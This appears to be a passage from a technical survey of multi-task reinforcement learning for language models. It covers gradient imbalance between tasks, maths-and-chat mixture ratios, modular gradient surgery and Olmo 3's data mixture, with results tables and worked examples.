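Replacing the discarded groups can make the imbalance worse. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops groups whose responses all receive the same reward and draws new prompts until the batch is full. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Task GRPO* that, in a mixed run, the replacements come disproportionately from whichever task loses fewer groups. Their sampler keeps drawing prompts for each task until that task has its planned number of usable groups or the sampler reaches a retry limit. In the example above, it would need about 112 maths prompts to get 64 usable groups, so the correction requires extra computation.

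Ramesh and colleagues combined this sampler with a rule that gives more weight to tasks on which the model is doing badly or improving slowly. On puzzles and other reasoning tasks, the full method raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on its weakest task by 16 to 28 percentage points over GRPO, and by about 6 over DAPO. Ramesh and colleagues tested only tasks with verifiable rewards and left other kinds of reward as an open question.

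Response speed also changes the mixture when a training system uses responses as soon as they are ready. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) describes how domains with quick responses exceed their planned share, and corrects this by sampling more often from domains that have fallen behind. The completed responses then matched the planned ratio, though this doesn't show that the model became more accurate. *MintAct* (2026), on a model that operates phones and computers, reports tenfold differences in speed between domains and gives each domain a quota in every update.

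### How Meta measured gradient size

A task can supply its planned share of usable groups and tokens and still have too much influence on training if its gradients are larger than those of other tasks. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (Wu, Samanta and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Meta and several universities, tested whether this happens. The researchers used GRPO to train instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B on two sets of tasks.

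- **Four domains:** programming contest problems (Code), reaching a target number with given numbers (Countdown), competition maths (MATH), and questions about financial tables and text (FinQA).
- **Maths only:** MATH, a harder set called DeepScaleR, and basic sums (Arithmetic).

The researchers sampled every task with equal probability, so dataset size did not affect the mixture. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1, and a badly formatted response earned 0. All the tasks were verifiable and the study used no reward model or AI judge, so the results don't show whether maths or chat would dominate a mixed batch.

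The size of a gradient is harder to measure than it seems. A batch gives only a noisy estimate $\hat g$ of the true gradient $g$, and the noise inflates its squared size:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g\|^2 = \|g\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{B}\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$$

Here $B$ is the batch size and $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance over all the parameters, which is large in a model with billions of them. A task with noisy gradients could therefore look more influential than it is. Wu and colleagues split each batch in half and took the dot product of the two halves' gradients. The noise in the two halves is independent, so its contribution to the dot product averages to zero, leaving $\|g\|^2$.

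To save computation, Meta's researchers measured gradients only in the last attention block, one of the model's repeated layers. They also checked the first and middle blocks of Qwen-3B and found the same pattern, in which Code and FinQA had the largest gradients and MATH the smallest.

### Large gradients, small gains

On Qwen-7B, Code's squared gradient was up to 15 times that of MATH. In the maths-only set, Arithmetic's was up to 33 times that of MATH and DeepScaleR. An update adds up gradients, not their squares, so the peak differences in influence are the square roots of these ratios, about 3.9-fold and 5.7-fold. If the gradients of MATH and DeepScaleR each have size 1 and Arithmetic's has size 5.7, Arithmetic accounts for 74% of the combined size with a third of the prompts.

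The tasks with the largest gradients were not the ones the model had the most to learn from, so learning potential does not justify their greater influence. Wu and colleagues measured a task's learning gain as its average training reward just after a step minus its average just before. Code had one of the lowest gains of the four domains. Arithmetic had the lowest gain of the three maths tasks in the second half of training, when the model had little left to learn from it. The model finished with 99.2% accuracy on the Arithmetic test.

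A simple case shows how one task can have a larger gradient than another without having more room for improvement. In this case, a task's shortfall from its best possible reward is $f(x) = \tfrac{c}{2}x^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the best parameter setting and $c$ is the steepness of the curve. The squared gradient is $c^2x^2 = 2c\,f(x)$. Within one task, $c$ is fixed, so a larger squared gradient means a larger shortfall. But if one task's $c$ is 33 times another's, its squared gradient is 33 times as large at the same shortfall. Wu and colleagues make this argument with more general bounds. A language model's reward doesn't follow such a simple curve, so the argument explains how the mismatch could arise but doesn't establish that it arose this way.

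### Sampling more from tasks with large gradients

Wu and colleagues also tried gradient-proportional sampling, which draws more prompts from tasks with larger gradients. If gradient size were a good guide to how much the model can learn, this should raise average accuracy. The probability of drawing task $i$ was

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\|g_i\|/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{\|g_j\|/\eta}}$$

with a minimum of 10% for every task. A smaller temperature $\eta$ concentrates sampling on the tasks with the largest gradients, and the main runs used 0.01. The table gives average test accuracy.

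| Model | Four domains, equal | Four domains, by gradient | Maths, equal | Maths, by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3B | 52.37 | 50.46 | 63.33 | 64.20 |
| Llama-3B | 46.62 | 46.12 | 55.60 | 55.20 |
| Qwen-7B | 61.97 | 60.48 | 69.67 | 66.00 |

The average fell in five of the six comparisons. On Qwen-7B, Code improved from 49.2 to 50.7, but Countdown fell from 59 to 53. In the maths-only runs, Arithmetic gained 0.4 points while DeepScaleR lost 7.2.

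Most of these differences may be chance. At a temperature of 0.1, sampling was nearly equal across tasks, yet Llama's four-domain average was still 2.9 points below that of the equal-sampling run. Only Qwen-7B's 3.7-point drop on maths is larger. The results are good evidence that sampling by gradient size doesn't help, but weak evidence that it hurts, and Wu and colleagues don't claim that it is always worse.

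The experiment also increased the existing imbalance. To measure how much the imbalance lowers accuracy under equal sampling, researchers would need to reduce it, for example by scaling each task's gradient to the same size. Wu and colleagues leave such corrections to future work.

### Why advantage, reward and length don't explain the gap

The advantage multiplies each response's gradient, and within a task, larger advantages generally came with larger gradients. This did not hold across tasks, as MATH tended to have much smaller gradients than FinQA at the same average absolute advantage. The gradient also depends on how sensitive a response's probability is to the parameters, which can differ between tasks.

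*Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a document-reading model, relies on GRPO's normalisation to keep advantages comparable across the tasks in a mixed batch. This doesn't guarantee that the tasks' gradients will also be comparable.

Training reward didn't account for the gap either. Within a task, gradients shrank as reward rose, but there was no consistent pattern across tasks. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that easy problems tend to produce larger gradients than hard ones. That fits Arithmetic but not Code, which had larger gradients than MATH even though Qwen-7B was much less accurate on Code.

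Prompt length also had no consistent relationship with gradient size. FinQA had long prompts, averaging 1,162 tokens, and large gradients, while Arithmetic had the shortest prompts, at 105 tokens, and the largest gradients in its set. Wu and colleagues found no clear link between response length and gradient size, and expected none because the loss is averaged over tokens.

That expectation may be too simple. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) reports that the size of a response's gradient is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the response's length, even after averaging. By that rule, shorter responses would have larger gradients, but length alone would produce a 33-fold gap in squared size only if one task's responses were 33 times as short as the other's. The rule also comes from measurements of single responses, whereas Wu and colleagues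 estimated the average gradient for a whole task. They conclude that the imbalance probably comes from inherent differences between the tasks, but say they can't yet explain it.

### Measurements that include preference rewards

Cai and colleagues provide the closest measurement for training on maths and chat together. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on maths scored by a checker and chat scored by a reward model, and plotted the ratio of the two tasks' gradient sizes during training. The sizes differed at many points, and the gradients often pointed in opposing directions. Because the loss was normalised within each group, the imbalance can't come simply from one task having more tokens. The result comes from a single model, though, and the accuracy scores don't separate the effect of unequal sizes from the effect of opposing directions.

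*Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* includes a joint run in which every batch contains equal amounts of maths, code, question answering and creative writing. An AI judge scores the writing. The table compares the jointly trained model with the models trained on one domain each.

| Domain | Single-domain expert | Joint training, equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 66.84 | 64.80 |
| Code | 52.67 | 48.61 |
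| Questions | 63.31 | 62.11 |
| Writing | 86.24 | 86.97 |

The joint model scored below the experts on all three verifiable tasks and slightly above the expert on writing. We would expect this if writing had more influence than its share of the prompts, but interference among the verifiable tasks could produce the same result. Each score comes from a single training run.

The choice of scorer may matter as much as the number of prompts. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes two joint runs on the same maths and chat prompts, one using a reward model for everything and the other using a checker for the maths half. The run with only a reward model kept the gains in maths and added most of the gains on open-ended tasks. Replacing the checker with a reward model also changes the effective mixture, because a reward model can give different scores to eight correct solutions that a checker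 would score identically. Those groups of solutions then stay in training, although the differences between their scores may have little to do with mathematics.

### Normalising by task

Per-task normalisation gives every group from a task the same divisor, as in EMA-GRPO, so it cancels the reward units but keeps near-ties small. Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *GoLongRL*, calculate the divisor from the standard deviations $\sigma_u$ of the task's groups:

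$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_u}{\sigma_{\text{task}}}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{task}} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{|U|}\textstyle\sum_{u\in U}\sigma_u^2}$$

Here $\mu_u$ is the average reward in the response's own group, and $U$ is the set of groups from that task. Suppose one chat group has near-tied scores of 7.02, 7.01, 7.00 and 6.99, and another has scores of 9, 7, 5 and 3. GRPO gives the best response in each group an advantage of +1.34. With the shared divisor of 1.58, the best response gets about +0.01 in the near-tied group and +1.90 in the other.

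Lv and colleagues trained models on nine long-document tasks, each with its own rule-based reward. They measured how much the average absolute advantage varied between tasks, as a fraction of its mean. The variation was 0.54 without any division, 0.34 with GRPO and 0.18 with per-task normalisation.

The gain in accuracy was small. Ordinary GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average from 53.0 to 62.2, and per-task normalisation together with a second adjustment for difficulty raised it to 63.0 on the same data. The method is also based on an analysis in which a task's gradient size grows with the spread of its rewards, but Wu and colleagues' results suggest that gradient sizes could still differ greatly between tasks even after the advantages match.

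A simpler safeguard is to set a minimum divisor, which was 0.05 in one run by Raj and colleagues. In their instruction-following task for Indian languages, this minimum applied to 39% of the groups whose rewards differed, so near-ties are evidently common enough for the choice of divisor to matter. However, a fixed minimum only makes sense for a known reward scale, since 0.05 would have almost no effect on scores that typically differ by several points.

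*Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* argues that subtracting and dividing can't change the shape of a reward distribution, so extreme scores and gaps between tasks remain. It proposes using each response's rank instead. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method on LongCat-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Meituan. The run combined maths, code, instruction following and writing, and a reward model supplied part of the writing reward.

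Their method orders the responses in a group by score, compresses large gaps and maps the results onto a bell curve. This stops one extreme score from dominating a group, but it still stretches the scores in a near-tied group to the full spread. A further step reduces double counting when two rewards for the same response overlap.

Better-balanced advantages did not reliably improve open-ended writing. LongCat-Flash scored 89.0 on the creative part of Arena-Hard with the full method and 82.5 with GRPO, and its WritingBench scores were 87.6 and 84.1. Maths and code scores mostly differed by less than three points. On a smaller model from the same family, the creative score fell from 30.1 before training to 26.1 with GRPO and to 21.5 with the full method, even as instruction following improved.

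## Maths and chat in one batch: mixture ratios and conflicting gradients

Even when two tasks have equal influence on an update, they may require opposite changes to the model. In February 2026, Cai and colleagues published the most direct test so far of combining maths scored by a checker and chat scored by a preference reward model in one batch. They trained the same models on the same prompts, both in sequence and in a mixture, and tried to remove the conflicting parts of the updates.

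They started from the base versions of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with no supervised stage. The maths set had about 8,500 problems, and a correct answer in the required format earned a reward of 1. The chat set had about 7,500 real user requests, and an open 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the replies. Every run used GRPO with 64 prompts per batch and eight responses per prompt. Runs normally made two passes through each dataset, so the mixed run took about 480 steps, the same as the two sequential stages combined.

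The maths average covers MATH-500, GSM8K and AIME 2024. The chat average covers WildBench, AlpacaEval 2 and a creative-writing test. The total average gives equal weight to eleven benchmarks: these six, two tests of instruction following, and three of general knowledge and logic.

### One domain after the other

The table shows Qwen's scores after different schedules.

| Training of Qwen-2.5-7B | Maths | Chat |
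|---|---|---|
| Maths only, two passes | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Maths only, four passes | 60.3 | 8.1 |
| Chat only, two passes | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Chat only, four passes | 58.7 | 50.7 |
| Maths (two), then chat (two) | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Chat (two), then maths (two) | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| Chat (four), then maths (two) | 61.6 | 47.2 |
| Chat (four), then maths (four) | 60.0 | 40.3 |
| Half-and-half mixture | 58.9 | 38.0 |

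Cai and colleagues distinguish two kinds of damage, forgetting and what they call rigidity. Forgetting is the loss of an earlier skill during a later stage. The chat score fell from 47.9 to 41.0 when maths training followed chat training, while the maths score fell only from 61.3 to 60.0 when chat training followed maths training. Rigidity means that the first stage reduces the gain from the second. The chat score reached 38.3 when chat training followed maths, almost ten points below chat training from the base model. The maths score reached 60.4 when maths training followed chat, about one point below the maths-only model.

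The maths differences are too small to interpret, since training the maths-only model for longer lowered its score by a point. The chat losses are better supported because they appear on both WildBench and AlpacaEval 2.

Cai and colleagues explain rigidity by changes in entropy. A maths stage leaves entropy low, so the model begins chat training with less varied responses, while a chat stage leaves entropy high, which they say helps the model explore during maths training. They therefore recommend training on chat first, whereas Omni-Thinker puts its open-ended task last.

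The entropy measurements fit the chat result, but they don't show that entropy caused it. To test that, researchers would have to hold entropy steady during the maths stage and see whether chat training then recovered its full effect. The claimed benefit for maths is also doubtful, because maths training after chat did no better than maths training alone.

The length of each stage made a large difference. A model trained for four passes on chat and then two on maths came close to the single-domain experts on both skills. Doubling the maths stage lowered the chat score by about seven points and did not improve maths. A developer who could stop the second stage early might avoid much of the forgetting.

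Answer format may account for some of the damage too. In preliminary runs, Cai and colleagues rewarded maths answers for correctness alone, and the maths score fell sharply during later chat training. When they also required the model to mark off its reasoning and its response in the right order, the maths score started lower but kept improving during chat training. A format requirement shouldn't teach much mathematics, so the model trained without one may have lost a consistent way of presenting answers.

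### The better order depends on the model

Llama's results contradict the advice to put chat first.

| Model and order | Maths | Chat | Total average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, maths then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen, chat then maths | 60.4 | 41.0 | 42.0 |
| Llama, maths then chat | 32.1 | 31.0 | 27.9 |
| Llama, chat then maths | 36.0 | −0.1 | 21.5 |

Chat training alone gave Llama a chat score of 29.2, and a maths stage afterwards removed all of it. When the maths stage came first, Llama reached 31.0 on chat, so the maths training had not made it less able to learn chat.

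One possible reason is that the maths stage had to change Llama more than Qwen. After chat training, Qwen already scored 54.8 on maths and then gained less than six points in the next stage, while Llama scored 5.0 and gained 31. Larger changes would be more likely to make a model lose its chat behaviour. Cai and colleagues don't test this explanation.

The case for training Qwen on chat first is also weaker than it appears from the totals. About two thirds of the 2.3-point advantage comes from the tests of general knowledge and logic, which neither stage trained directly.

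Adding a third stage of instruction following made the order matter far more. Qwen scored 59.9 on maths when trained on chat, then maths, then instruction following, but 0.9 when maths came before chat. Its average on general knowledge and logic was higher in the second case, at 35.3, so a general collapse can't explain the low maths score. A change in answer format is again a plausible cause, though the published results don't show whether it is the cause.

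### Changing the share of maths

Cai and colleagues also trained Qwen on mixtures with 10%, 50% and 90% maths. The maths score rose with the maths share, but even at 90% it stayed below that of the maths-only model after two passes. Chat scores had no simple relationship with the mixture ratio. The researchers conclude that changing the proportions cannot remove the interference between the two domains.

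The number of maths prompts each model saw can explain the rise in maths scores without any interference. If each run lasted 480 steps, the model trained on 10% maths saw about 3,100 maths prompts, or roughly a third of one pass through the dataset. It would probably have scored lower than the expert even if the other 90% of the batch had been empty.

At 90% maths, too little practice is a less likely explanation. A 480-step run would include about 27,600 maths prompts, more than three passes. But Cai and colleagues don't give step counts for the uneven mixtures. They also compare the 90% run with the two-pass expert, which happened to score a point higher than the four-pass one. The remaining gap could be interference or ordinary variation between runs.

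The half-and-half run is easier to judge because it had about as many maths prompts as the two-pass expert. It scored 2.4 points lower than the expert, and more than half of that gap comes from AIME, where the difference is five correct answers out of 120 attempts. A useful control would keep 32 maths prompts in each batch for the same 480 steps and leave out the chat prompts. Any gap between that run and the mixed one would be due to chat.

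In the matched comparison, the gap is much larger for chat. The mixed model scored 38.0 and the chat-only model 47.9, although nearly all of the difference comes from AlpacaEval 2.

The effective mixture ratios in the sweep are also unknown, because Cai and colleagues don't report how many maths groups had identical rewards.

### When two gradients conflict

Cai and colleagues looked for interference within a batch by computing separate gradients for maths and chat and measuring the angle between them. The cosine of that angle is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In Llama's mixed run, the cosine was often negative, so a step that helped one task would tend to hurt the other.

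Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients in the direction of improvement are $g_1=(1,0)$ for maths and $g_2=(-1,2)$ for chat. Ordinary training adds them and moves the model by $(0,2)$. The dot product of a small step and a task's gradient estimates how much the step helps that task. Here it is 0 for maths and 4 for chat, so maths gains nothing by this estimate.

PCGrad, a method from 2020, changes the gradients before adding them. If their dot product is negative, it removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

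$$g_1' = g_1-\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\,g_2, \qquad g_2' = g_2-\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|^2}\,g_1$$

Here the dot product is −1, so $g_1'=(0.8,0.4)$ and $g_2'=(0,2)$. Their sum is $(0.8,2.4)$, which gives 0.8 for maths and still 4 for chat, so both tasks now improve.

The new step is also 26% longer than the old one. If we shorten it to the original length, maths gains 0.63 and chat gains 3.16. For a step of fixed size, then, some of the improvement in maths comes from reducing the gain in chat.

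With two tasks, we can rewrite the projected sum as a weighted sum of the original gradients. If their cosine is $-c$, then

$$g_1'+g_2'=\left(1+c\,\frac{\|g_2\|}{\|g_1\|}\right)g_1+\left(1+c\,\frac{\|g_1\|}{\|g_2\|}\right)g_2$$

In the example, the weights are 2 for maths and 1.2 for chat. The shorter gradient always gets the larger increase. If the gradients have the same length, both weights rise equally and the step changes length but not direction.

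Projecting the whole gradient therefore in effect shifts the mixture ratio at every step towards the task with the smaller gradient. Some of the benefit could come from correcting the kind of imbalance in gradient size that Meta measured. Scaling the two gradients to equal lengths without projection would help test this, but Cai and colleagues don't report such a control.

### Surgery one module at a time

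Cai and colleagues apply PCGrad separately to each module of the network, and call this modular gradient surgery. Each layer has an attention block that moves information between tokens, a feed-forward block (or MLP) that processes each token separately, and small normalisation components that keep the numbers in a steady range.

The method works as follows at each training step:

1. Compute one gradient for the maths prompts and another for the chat prompts.
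2. Split both gradients into the parts that belong to each module.
3. Take the dot product of the two parts within each module.
4. Where it is negative, project each part as in PCGrad. Leave the other modules alone.
5. Add the resulting gradients and update the model.

With more than two tasks, the algorithm compares each task with the others in random order.

The global version of surgery checks for conflict once across the entire network, which can go wrong in two ways. If one module has a dot product of −5 and another has +3, the total is −2, so global surgery changes both modules even though the tasks agree in the second. If the values are −1 and +3, the total is +2, so global surgery changes neither module even though the tasks conflict in the first. Modular surgery checks each module separately. It can also favour maths in one module and chat in another, which no single mixture ratio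 can do.

### Gains over plain mixing

The next table compares the methods after two passes through each dataset. The chat-only models provide a reference.

| Method | Qwen maths | Qwen chat | Qwen total | Llama maths | Llama chat | Llama total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mixing | 58.9 | 38.0 | 40.4 | 34.1 | 23.4 | 25.9 |
| Global surgery | 58.7 | 49.4 | 44.2 | 37.3 | 28.5 | 30.1 |
| Modular surgery | 60.0 | 50.6 | 44.9 | 33.5 | 32.8 | 30.2 |
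| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 | 42.4 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 18.9 |

Modular surgery raised the total average by 4.5 points on Qwen and 4.3 on Llama, though AlpacaEval 2 accounts for about two thirds of the Qwen gain. Maths scores hardly changed on either model. The Qwen model trained with modular surgery matched or exceeded the chat-only model on chat while keeping nearly all of the maths-only model's maths score.

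Applying surgery one module at a time added little to these totals. Global surgery achieved 3.8 of the 4.5 points on Qwen and 4.2 of the 4.3 on Llama. The larger benefit in this test came from using projection at all, although Cai and colleagues argue that global surgery is too conservative. The choice between the two versions mainly affected the balance on Llama, where global surgery did better on maths and modular surgery did better on chat.

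Plain mixing was also a weak baseline on Qwen. The chat-only model had a higher total average, despite training for half as many steps and on no maths problems. Another baseline, which kept the mixture but normalised the advantages of each task, reached 41.9. Part of the improvement over plain mixing therefore did not require computing separate gradients.

### A third task and longer training

Cai and colleagues then added about 7,900 instruction-following prompts and rewarded each response for the fraction of constraints it met. The table gives the total averages.

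| Method | Qwen, three tasks | Llama, three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mixing | 44.6 | 27.3 |
| Global surgery | 43.0 | 30.3 |
| Modular surgery | 45.0 | 32.6 |

On Llama, modular surgery's advantage over plain mixing grew to 5.3 points, and this time modular surgery clearly beat the global version. On Qwen, the advantage shrank to 0.4 points, and plain mixing scored slightly higher on both maths and chat.

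The cause was an improvement in plain mixing, which raised Qwen's chat score from 38.0 to 49.3 once the instruction data was added, close to what surgery had achieved with two tasks. If a fixed conflict between maths and chat had caused the original loss, adding a third task should not have removed it so easily. Instruction data may teach something that also raises chat benchmark scores, or the two-task run may have scored low by chance. Repeated runs would help to distinguish these explanations, but Cai and colleagues don't report any.

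With twice as much training, modular surgery continued to improve, with a relative gain of about 3% on maths. The table of schedules shows that doubling both stages of chat-then-maths training slightly lowered both scores, with chat falling from 41.0 to 40.3 and maths from 60.4 to 60.0. Doubling only the chat stage worked better and would have been a stronger baseline.

### Which modules matter, and the cost

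Cai and colleagues left one type of module out of the surgery at a time to find out where the conflicts do most harm. Leaving out the feed-forward blocks lowered chat scores. Leaving out the attention blocks or normalisation lowered both chat and maths scores, and the drop was especially large for normalisation, which has the fewest parameters. They suggest that conflicts in normalisation have an unusually strong effect on behaviour because it controls the scale of the signals that reach the other components.

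In another test, they applied surgery only to the modules with the largest gradients. With the top 10%, the trade-off was similar to that in the first ablations. With the top 1%, chat improved, but maths ended only slightly above the base model. Maths therefore seems to depend on changes spread across many modules. Each experiment changes training in only one part of the network, so the results don't show how the modules' effects combine.

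The extra calculation took only about 163 seconds in a run of around 30 hours. Memory is the greater concern, because the method has to keep a separate gradient for every task. At two bytes per parameter, one gradient for a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes. Keeping an original and a projected gradient for both tasks would take 56 gigabytes, or 7 gigabytes on each of eight processors if they share the storage equally.

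Cai and colleagues used this kind of sharing and found the overhead manageable. Liang and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried PCGrad with four domains. Their own method updates on one domain at a time, partly to avoid storing all the gradients at once.

### Tests and criticism from other groups

Projection guarantees improvement on both tasks only for very small steps along accurately measured gradients. *MCPDisCo* (2026), which uses the same projection to train agents, points out that the guarantee does not cover real optimiser steps or noisy estimates. GRPO's gradients are noisy because they come from a small sample of responses. *On the Plasticity and Stability for Post-Training Large Language Models* therefore proposes a softer projection that accounts for the uncertainty in each gradient. Liang and colleagues also warn that correcting conflicts after they appear can amplify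 noise.

The closest independent test is *CARE-RL* (Zhang, Wu and Lu, 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B on 8,000 prompts each from maths, chat and instruction following, with modular surgery as one of five baselines. Their own method averaged 47.9 on Qwen2.5-7B and 50.7 on Qwen3-4B, beating the best baseline by 1.0 and 0.9 points, so modular surgery averaged at most 46.9 and 49.8.

CARE-RL trains on instruction following, chat and maths in that order. After each stage, it records the main directions in which the parameters moved. During later stages, it reduces any movement against those directions to a fifth of its size and increases movement along them by 20%. This applies the idea behind gradient surgery to sequential training. But CARE-RL also uses a new generative reward model for chat, so its lead doesn't show that sequential training is better than mixing.

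In *Harmony in Diversity*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection, arguing that methods for suppressing conflict also suppress useful transfer. A task's gradient is an average over many responses. Some steps in a maths solution, such as making a plan, may help with code, while others interfere with it. If the helpful effects add up to +3 and the harmful ones to −3, the total is zero, and a method that uses only the total has nothing to preserve or correct.

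Yu and colleagues instead compare short segments of responses and reward helpful relationships between them. Over three random seeds, their method beat existing ways of reducing interference, including modular surgery, by more than three points on average, and single-domain training by about one point. Their domains were maths, code, science, tool use and safety, so the results don't show whether it would help with preference-scored chat.

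Some researchers have found little conflict between tasks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths, science, logic and code. The parameter changes from separate reinforcement learning runs were almost at right angles, with cosines of around 0.00001. Training on the tasks in sequence gave an average score of 49.1, compared with 45.3 for mixed training.

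They attribute the small overlap partly to how GRPO calculates advantages. The advantages in a group add to zero, so any gradient direction that all the responses share cancels out. Only the differences between better and worse responses remain, and these may have little in common across tasks. However, all four tasks were checkable. The researchers also compared the total changes from separate runs, whereas Cai and colleagues compared gradients within one run.

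*Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* offers a way to reconcile these findings. In its joint run on four domains, the gradients for maths and question answering were nearly at right angles across the whole model, but they consistently conflicted in some modules and agreed in others. This supports looking for conflict in individual modules. In the sequential run, however, maths lost more during question answering, which is checkable, than during open-ended creative writing (6.6 points, then a further 2.2).

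Training can also damage a skill without any visible conflict between gradients. Once a model has learned maths well, its maths gradient is close to zero, so the gradient gives little warning that later changes will do harm. Even a small change to a parameter can do harm if maths performance is very sensitive to that parameter. The researchers found that maths was four to seven times as sensitive to the changes they suspected of causing the damage as to random ones. When they reversed a selected 9.8% of the changes from training on question answering, the model recovered 57% of its lost maths accuracy and lost only 0.13 points on question answering.

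A short extra round of maths training worked better still. It raised the maths score from 57.66 to 66.04 after the full sequence and gave the model an average of 66.39 across the four domains. Joint training averaged 65.62, and Liang and colleagues' method averaged 65.30, even though it had beaten joint training by three points in their own experiments. Each score comes from a single run, so the small differences between the averages are less convincing than the recovery in maths.

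## Olmo 3 and other released models: how the mixture was chosen

Cai and colleagues could test maths shares of 10%, 50% and 90% because they had only two datasets and each run took little more than a day. Developers of a released model usually combine many more datasets in much longer runs, so they can try only a few mixtures. The best-documented case is Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training recipe, and the institute has released the data, code, training logs and intermediate checkpoints.

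The Olmo 3 family includes Think models, which reason at length before answering, and Instruct models, which answer directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on pairs of responses, and finally a single mixed stage of reinforcement learning.

### Four domains and their rewards

The Think models' reinforcement learning data has 104,869 prompts, and the Instruct models' has 171,950.

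| Domain | Think prompts | Think share | Instruct share | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 30,186 | 29% | 37% | 1 if the answer matches the reference, otherwise 0 |
| Instruction following | 30,186 | 29% | 22% | 1 if the reply meets every constraint, otherwise 0 |
| Code | 23,110 | 22% | 12% | Unit tests, scored as all-or-nothing or as the fraction passed |
| General chat | 21,387 | 20% | 29% | An AI judge's score from 0 to 1 |

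The judge was Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode turned off. It compared the response with a reference answer if the prompt had one, and otherwise scored the response alone.

"General chat" covers more than conversation. In the Think data it has three parts of 7,129 prompts each: college exam questions with objective answers, Tülu 3 prompts for which the team had extracted reference answers, and real user requests from a collection called WildChat. Only the WildChat prompts appear to have had no reference answers, so fully open-ended prompts made up about 7% of the mixture.

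Even those prompts needed balancing because WildChat contains a lot of role-play. One character, Natsuki, appeared 1,284 times in an intermediate set of 57,819 chat prompts, so the team limited each character to ten prompts.

The judge may have had less influence than a 20% share suggests. Olmo 3 uses a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a judge whose scores fall in a narrow range has a much weaker effect on the model. Rewards in all four domains are between 0 and 1, but if the judge gives four chat replies 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, the advantages are only +0.05 and −0.05, a tenth of those in a maths group with two right answers and two wrong ones.

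Olmo 3 also averages the loss over tokens and replaces groups whose rewards are all identical, so the effective mixture ratio can differ from the ratio of prompts.

### How the team settled on the shares

Ettinger and colleagues write that reinforcement learning runs were too long and expensive for them to test every combination of datasets. They trained an intermediate model on one dataset at a time and watched its benchmark scores for the first 500 to 1,000 steps. They tested changes to the algorithm mainly on maths, and occasionally ran a full mixture to check that training stayed stable.

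For its final mixture, Olmo 3 picked the most promising datasets and gave more weight to the higher-quality ones. It kept the domains roughly equal in size, with slightly more maths and instruction following because these had seemed most effective in the single-dataset runs.

The team also adjusted the mixture according to difficulty. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model attempted each prompt eight times, and the team removed prompts it answered correctly six or more times (a success rate above 62.5%). They also halved the number of prompts for eight types of maths and logic problem that were especially hard for the model. They reused the smaller model's mixture for the 32-billion-parameter model because they lacked the time and computing power to develop another.

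This procedure is a sensible way to reject bad datasets, but it can't find the best ratio. A dataset that helps when used alone may add little when combined with a similar one, or may interfere with another domain, and detecting either effect requires runs with different mixtures.

Ettinger and colleagues tried one alternative schedule for the Instruct models, training on maths alone first and then on a mixture without maths. They report that this worked less well, but don't give scores.

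### Instruction following alone and in the mixture

The clearest evidence for mixing comes from two runs that started from the same 7-billion-parameter Think model after supervised fine-tuning. One trained only on instruction-following data, and the other on the full mixture. Ettinger and colleagues plotted IFEval against AlpacaEval during training.

In the instruction-only run, AlpacaEval scores fell as IFEval scores rose. The mixed run reached similar IFEval scores while keeping AlpacaEval scores high. Pyatkin and colleagues had seen the same loss of chat quality when they trained Tülu 3 with only a constraint checker.

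The mixed model did about as well on IFEval, so less practice at instruction following probably doesn't explain the better chat scores. Ettinger and colleagues credit the judge's reward, which they say keeps the model writing well-formed replies. That is plausible, but the maths and code prompts could have helped too. A run with only instruction-following and chat prompts would test their explanation more directly.

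A simplified example shows how the judge could have this effect. Suppose the model starts to fill its replies with headings and repeated keywords. On instruction-following prompts, this habit raises the average reward from 0.80 to 0.90. On chat prompts, it lowers the judge's score from 0.70 to 0.40. With only instruction-following data, the habit increases the average reward by 0.10, so training reinforces it. With Olmo 3's shares of 29% and 20%, and no effect on maths or code, the change in average reward is

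$$0.29 \times 0.10 \;-\; 0.20 \times 0.30 = -0.031$$

Training on the mixture therefore discourages the habit. The instruction-following reward stays at 0.80 when it could have reached 0.90, but the model avoids a much larger loss in chat quality. In general, the mixture discourages a habit whenever the chat share times the loss on chat exceeds the instruction-following share times the gain on instruction following. In this example, the chat share only has to be a little more than a third of the instruction-following share to meet that condition.

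This protection works only if the habit appears on both kinds of prompt. A model could learn to repeat keywords only when a user sets countable constraints, and the judge would never score those replies. AlpacaEval might not reveal the problem either, since it tests general requests. Yoon and colleagues found that checker training lowered the quality of replies to constraint prompts, so a high AlpacaEval score doesn't show that mixing solves the whole problem.

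### Why the training reward rose more slowly

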